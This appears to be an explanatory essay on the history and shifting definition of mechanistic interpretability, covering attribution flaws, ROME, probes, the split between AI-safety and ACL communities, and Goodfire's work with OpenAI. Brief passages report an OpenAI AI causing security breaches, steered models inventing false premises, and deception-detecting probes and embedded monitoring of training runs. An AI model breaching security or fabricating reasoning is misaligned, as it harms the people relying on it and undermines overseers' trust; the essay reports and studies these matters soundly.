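Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues found a different flaw, which affects methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. For the edge neuron with weights 1, 0 and −1 and input 9, 5 and 2, the resulting map is 9, 0 and −2. If every pixel becomes brighter by 10, the input is 19, 15 and 12. The neuron's activation is still 7, but the map changes to 19, 0 and −12. The right-hand pixel now looks more than half as important as the left-hand one, up from about a fifth.

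Olah's group expected claims about circuits to be easier to test. But Heap's team later found that sparse autoencoders have much the same problem as saliency maps, because they can give similar results on trained and untrained transformers.

### From reverse engineering to looking inside

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer the computations of transformers, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a binary. A binary is the form of a program that a computer runs, without the names and comments that help people read it. The comparison is imperfect because a network, unlike a binary, does not come from source code that somebody wrote, so a readable version may not exist.

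The reverse-engineering definition was still standard when Wang's team described its circuit in November 2022. It has since loosened, according to *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post says the term now covers any technique that uses a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behavior. Nanda's team adopted nearly the same definition in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* but acknowledged that the field has no consensus. People who still hope to reverse engineer whole networks now call their goal "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

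The field's main workshop loosened its definition too. In 2024, its organizers wrote about reverse engineering the algorithms in neural networks into mechanisms people can understand. The call for papers from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) covered any work that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe think this change may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. They count four meanings in current use:

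- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from its input to its output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

A causal mechanism in this sense is a function that turns causes into effects, both of which are variables. Work doesn't count as mechanistic if it only tests a model's inputs and outputs, or only shows that an activation correlates with some property of the text.

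### Four borderline cases

The broad cultural meaning includes everything in the following table. The other three meanings often disagree.

| Research | Finds causes inside the network? | Describes internals? | From the mechanistic community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Not by itself | Yes | Depends on the researchers |
| Sparse autoencoder, no interventions | No | Yes | Usually |
| ROME, a method for editing facts | Partly | Yes | No, in Nanda's 2022 guide |
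| Gradient attribution to internal parts | Approximately | Yes | Often |

The 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes linear probes but warns that they detect correlations rather than causal variables. One reader of the LessWrong post thought it "perverse" to call such work mechanistic when it has nothing to do with mechanisms.

Researchers can get causal evidence from a probe by adding an intervention. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained probes on the activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, which changed the answer in more than half of cases, significantly more often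 than pushing at right angles to it. Some models then stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, while others made up false premises. The researchers call this "mechanistic evidence," which is fair in the narrow technical sense, although the experiments don't explain how the model reached its early answer.

A sparse autoencoder that nobody has used for interventions fails the narrow technical test for the same reason a probe does. This is awkward because autoencoders were the community's most popular tool for about two years. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature passes because the team changed it and observed what Claude wrote.

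ROME comes from the 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues that Nanda credited with activation patching. It can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The researchers added noise to the model's input for "Eiffel Tower" and then restored its normal activations, a few at a time, to find out which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to neuron layers in the middle of the model, so they edited the weights W of one such layer. Let k be the list of numbers that reaches these weights for the Eiffel Tower, and v the output that would produce the new fact. A simplified version of the edit is

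W(new) = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new weights by k gives v, as intended. Inputs at right angles to k produce the same output as before.

ROME uses activation patching to search for a layer to edit. The search is causal, but a person could make the edit without understanding how the layer works, and Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the search is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. In Nanda's guide to the field, he counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not ROME. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as a sign that the categories had stopped making sense. It would be reasonable to distinguish explaining a model from editing it, but that distinction concerns the purpose of the research, not whether it studies mechanisms.

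Gradient attribution is an odd thing to include, since Olah chose the name to set his work apart from methods based on gradients. Researchers adopted it because patching every part of a model separately takes too long. They estimate the effect of swapping an activation a for another activation a′ as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × g

where g is the gradient, meaning how much the output changes for a small change in a. One pass back through the network gives g for every part at once. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 2). If a rises from 3 to 5, the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, which is correct. If a rises from 1 to 5, the output really rises by 3, but g is 0 at the starting point, so the estimate is 0. The saliency map that was blank for the input 2, 5, 9 had the same flaw. At least with internal parts, researchers can check the most important estimates by actually swapping the activations.

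Some researchers who study causality, including Atticus Geiger, want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. An explanation of induction heads alone would not qualify, because it would also have to cover how the model recognizes a repeated pattern and turns the copied token into a prediction. This definition would exclude most of the field's early work, and few researchers have adopted it.

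### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers had an account of mechanisms before mechanistic interpretability existed. In biology, a mechanistic explanation shows how something's parts work together to produce what it does, such as how a heart's valves and muscle pump blood. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the same way.

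The two philosophers describe several activities that scientists combine and repeat. Decomposition breaks what a system does into smaller functions. Localization assigns each function to a part, and scientists test the assignment by experimentally changing the part. Recomposition puts the system back together, and the handmade curve detectors are a good example.

Kästner and Crook contrast this with what they call the "divide-and-conquer" strategy of most other work on explaining AI, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each one to a situation. For example, LIME approximates a classifier's behavior near a single input with a simple weighted sum. This can help people judge a particular decision, but it doesn't show how the system will behave in new situations.

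One of their examples is the typographic attack on CLIP. They argue that ordinary testing could not have predicted such errors, but that the discovery of multimodal neurons made them easy to explain. The second claim is stronger than the first, because a tester who happened to try written labels would have found the problem without looking at any neurons. Still, studying the neurons gave researchers a reason to try such labels.

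Their account settles the borderline cases better than a list of approved methods would. A probe contributes to a mechanistic explanation if it helps locate a function and experiments then test the result, but it contributes little if no experiments follow. However, the account doesn't separate the two communities, since Lakretz's study of number neurons meets its standard and came out before the Circuits thread.

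### From Google Brain to Anthropic

Olah began this work at Google and continued it at OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders decided to make interpretability central to the new company.

The group also had its own journal for several years. Olah and Shan Carter launched Distill in March 2017, when they were colleagues at Google Brain. It published peer-reviewed articles as web pages with interactive diagrams, which suited pictures of thousands of neurons. *Feature Visualization*, the activation atlas and the Circuits thread all appeared there.

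Distill's editors paused the journal in July 2021, three months after the Circuits thread ended. They cited burnout among the volunteers who ran it, and doubted that authors still needed a journal when they could publish their articles themselves. Anthropic's team did so that December, on a website called the Transformer Circuits Thread.

Publishing on its own site let the team write at any length and use whatever diagrams it liked. It also meant the team didn't have to satisfy conference reviewers, who might have asked about earlier research on language models.

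### A community outside the conferences

Many people who took up this work after 2021 came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of them believed that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger.

Until mid-2023, these researchers mostly shared their results on blogs, on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Slack and Discord groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed publishing interpretability research at all, because it might help companies build more dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with academics. Popular guides for newcomers often began their account of language model research with work from 2021 or 2022, so a reader could study the field without learning about earlier work.

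MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training program that started in 2021, became an important route into the field. It pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. According to MATS, its summer 2024 program included a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, with projects on mechanistic interpretability as well as evaluation, oversight and governance. One participant later co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

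Some of the field's money came from charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, these charities gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. University groups concerned with existential risk also discussed the subject over free meals. By 2024, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech observed that people who hadn't yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

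Language researchers already had their own institutions and several years of reviewed papers on interpretability when Anthropic published its first paper on transformers. In 2018, they held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing neural networks for language, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. ACL's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

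Each group could easily misread the other's absence. Newcomers who saw few language researchers on their forums might conclude that those researchers weren't interested, when many of them didn't know the forums existed.

### The 2023 panel

In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL conferences. He thought meeting at the same conferences would help the community grow, even if the two groups disagreed about methods. That year's BlackboxNLP also held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where participants from both groups discussed the divide.

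Nanda, who took part in the discussion, conceded that his community had begun publishing at general machine learning conferences but not in venues specializing in language. One obstacle had been ACL's restrictions on when authors could post a paper online before review, a serious inconvenience for people used to sharing results on forums within days. ACL changed the rules in 2024.

### Culture or method

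Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the divide mainly to culture. In their own history, they place a paper on the mechanistic side if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic community or AI safety, and on the older side if its lead authors have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, similarly wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network."

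Nanda's 2022 guide supports this explanation. In it, Nanda gave no strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability but wrote that the field "feels distinct," citing its culture, its taste in research problems and its standards of evidence. The borderline cases also support the explanation, since the community embraced autoencoders without interventions, while its best-known guide left out a paper that used causal methods to locate facts.

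The argument that method sets the field apart rests mostly on its early work. Olah's group started from the network instead of a linguistic question, so it read weights and built models with no neurons, which few language researchers had a reason to do. Kästner and Crook's distinction also fits, since a long investigation of one network differs from a collection of separate studies, even if each study uses the same tools.

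The two explanations also apply to different periods. Method explains the split well in 2020 and 2021, when the Circuits thread and the work on attention-only transformers had few close counterparts, but poorly from 2023 onward, after the newcomers had taken up probes, steering and gradients. Some of the angriest complaints about missing citations date from those later years, which suggests that the social divide outlasted much of the technical one.

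Culture may also have affected the choice of methods. Someone worried about a future model's hidden intentions has reason to look for things nobody has thought of yet, while a linguist can reasonably start with grammar. This makes it hard to separate the effects of culture from those of method.

### The workshops and a reported rejection

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at ICML in 2024. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei complained of "cultural resistance in academia" and cited reports that ICML had rejected a very popular workshop on the subject on what seemed like pretexts. If the reports were true, he wrote, such behavior was shortsighted when academics were looking for ways to stay relevant in AI.

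The organizers held the next workshop at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in December 2025. This fits the report that ICML rejected the workshop, but doesn't show why. ICML received about 150 workshop proposals that year. It was evidently still open to the topic and to the people working on it, since it accepted a related workshop, the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025). One poster there, co-written by Stefan Heimersheim, tested probes for detecting deception. Heimersheim then helped organize the NeurIPS workshop.

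Good workshop proposals can be rejected without any hostility, as a later account of the selection process shows. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, the workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette (2026), report that they received 247 proposals for 44 places and made all the decisions without outside reviewers. They first cut the list to about 70 proposals, all of which they were confident would have made great workshops, and then had to reject about 26 of those. They also had to weigh returning workshops against new groups that wanted to cover the same topic.

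A process like this leaves a lot to personal taste, as the chairs acknowledge. A rejected organizer might well see a small objection as a pretext, and might occasionally be right. But Neu and Paquette are describing the 2026 selection, when they accepted the mechanistic interpretability workshop, so their account doesn't establish what happened the year before.

The subject still drew a large audience. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 event, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno put attendance at the NeurIPS workshop at more than 600. They designed the new program around the debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, which was a disagreement within the community rather than with language researchers.

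By then the two communities had mixed considerably. NeurIPS (2025) lists Nanda among the workshop's organizers, but also Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe, who had written the history of the divide with Saphra a year earlier. Language researchers had also adopted the newcomers' tools and label. One of the 28 full papers BlackboxNLP accepted in 2025 presents a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (BlackboxNLP, *Accepted Papers*). *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ACL paper, surveys "actionable mechanistic interpretability" in language models.

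### What counts as mechanistic now

Posters at recent workshops cover far more than circuits. The program of the second New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, held at Northeastern University in Boston in August 2025, includes work on how language models plan ahead, the geometry of their word embeddings, and whether an image generator "knows" what it is writing when it draws text (NEMI, 2025). When a LessWrong reader doubted that people called linear probes mechanistic, another replied with a link to the posters from the 2026 ICML workshop.

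The organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had encouraged this variety. In their *Reminder* (2025) to authors, they invited replications, critiques, software, datasets and teaching materials, and warned that they would reject papers that hid important limitations. A broad definition helps people with different methods meet and check one another's work, but it also makes the name less informative. Someone who reads that a company uses mechanistic interpretability can't tell whether it has traced a circuit or trained a simple classifier on activations.

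### Goodfire and the companies

Private investment has made that ambiguity more important. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, sells a platform for examining and adjusting the insides of AI models. The company says its staff includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as professors on leave.

Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, according to the company's *Announcing Our $50M Series A*. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, SiliconANGLE reported in *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned that some of the field's generous funding might disappear if the AI safety community lost interest in mechanistic interpretability. Investors have since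 given the field a source of money that doesn't depend on that community's opinion.

OpenAI also became interested. In the summer of 2026, its staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined the offer because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

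The two companies agreed to work together instead. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will study the models' internals to monitor training runs and find problems. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Apollo Research, another of the four, will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from these reports, but it can't remove findings merely because they are unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

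The arrangement lets interpretability researchers from outside OpenAI test their methods on models they could not otherwise examine. It also complicates the dispute over whether neurons are easy to understand, because Goodfire's researchers produced much of the recent evidence that they are, and the company earns money by helping customers understand networks. This financial interest makes independent studies more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss Goodfire's results, particularly those from open models that anyone can check. Few outsiders will be able to repeat whatever Goodfire finds inside OpenAI's unreleased models.
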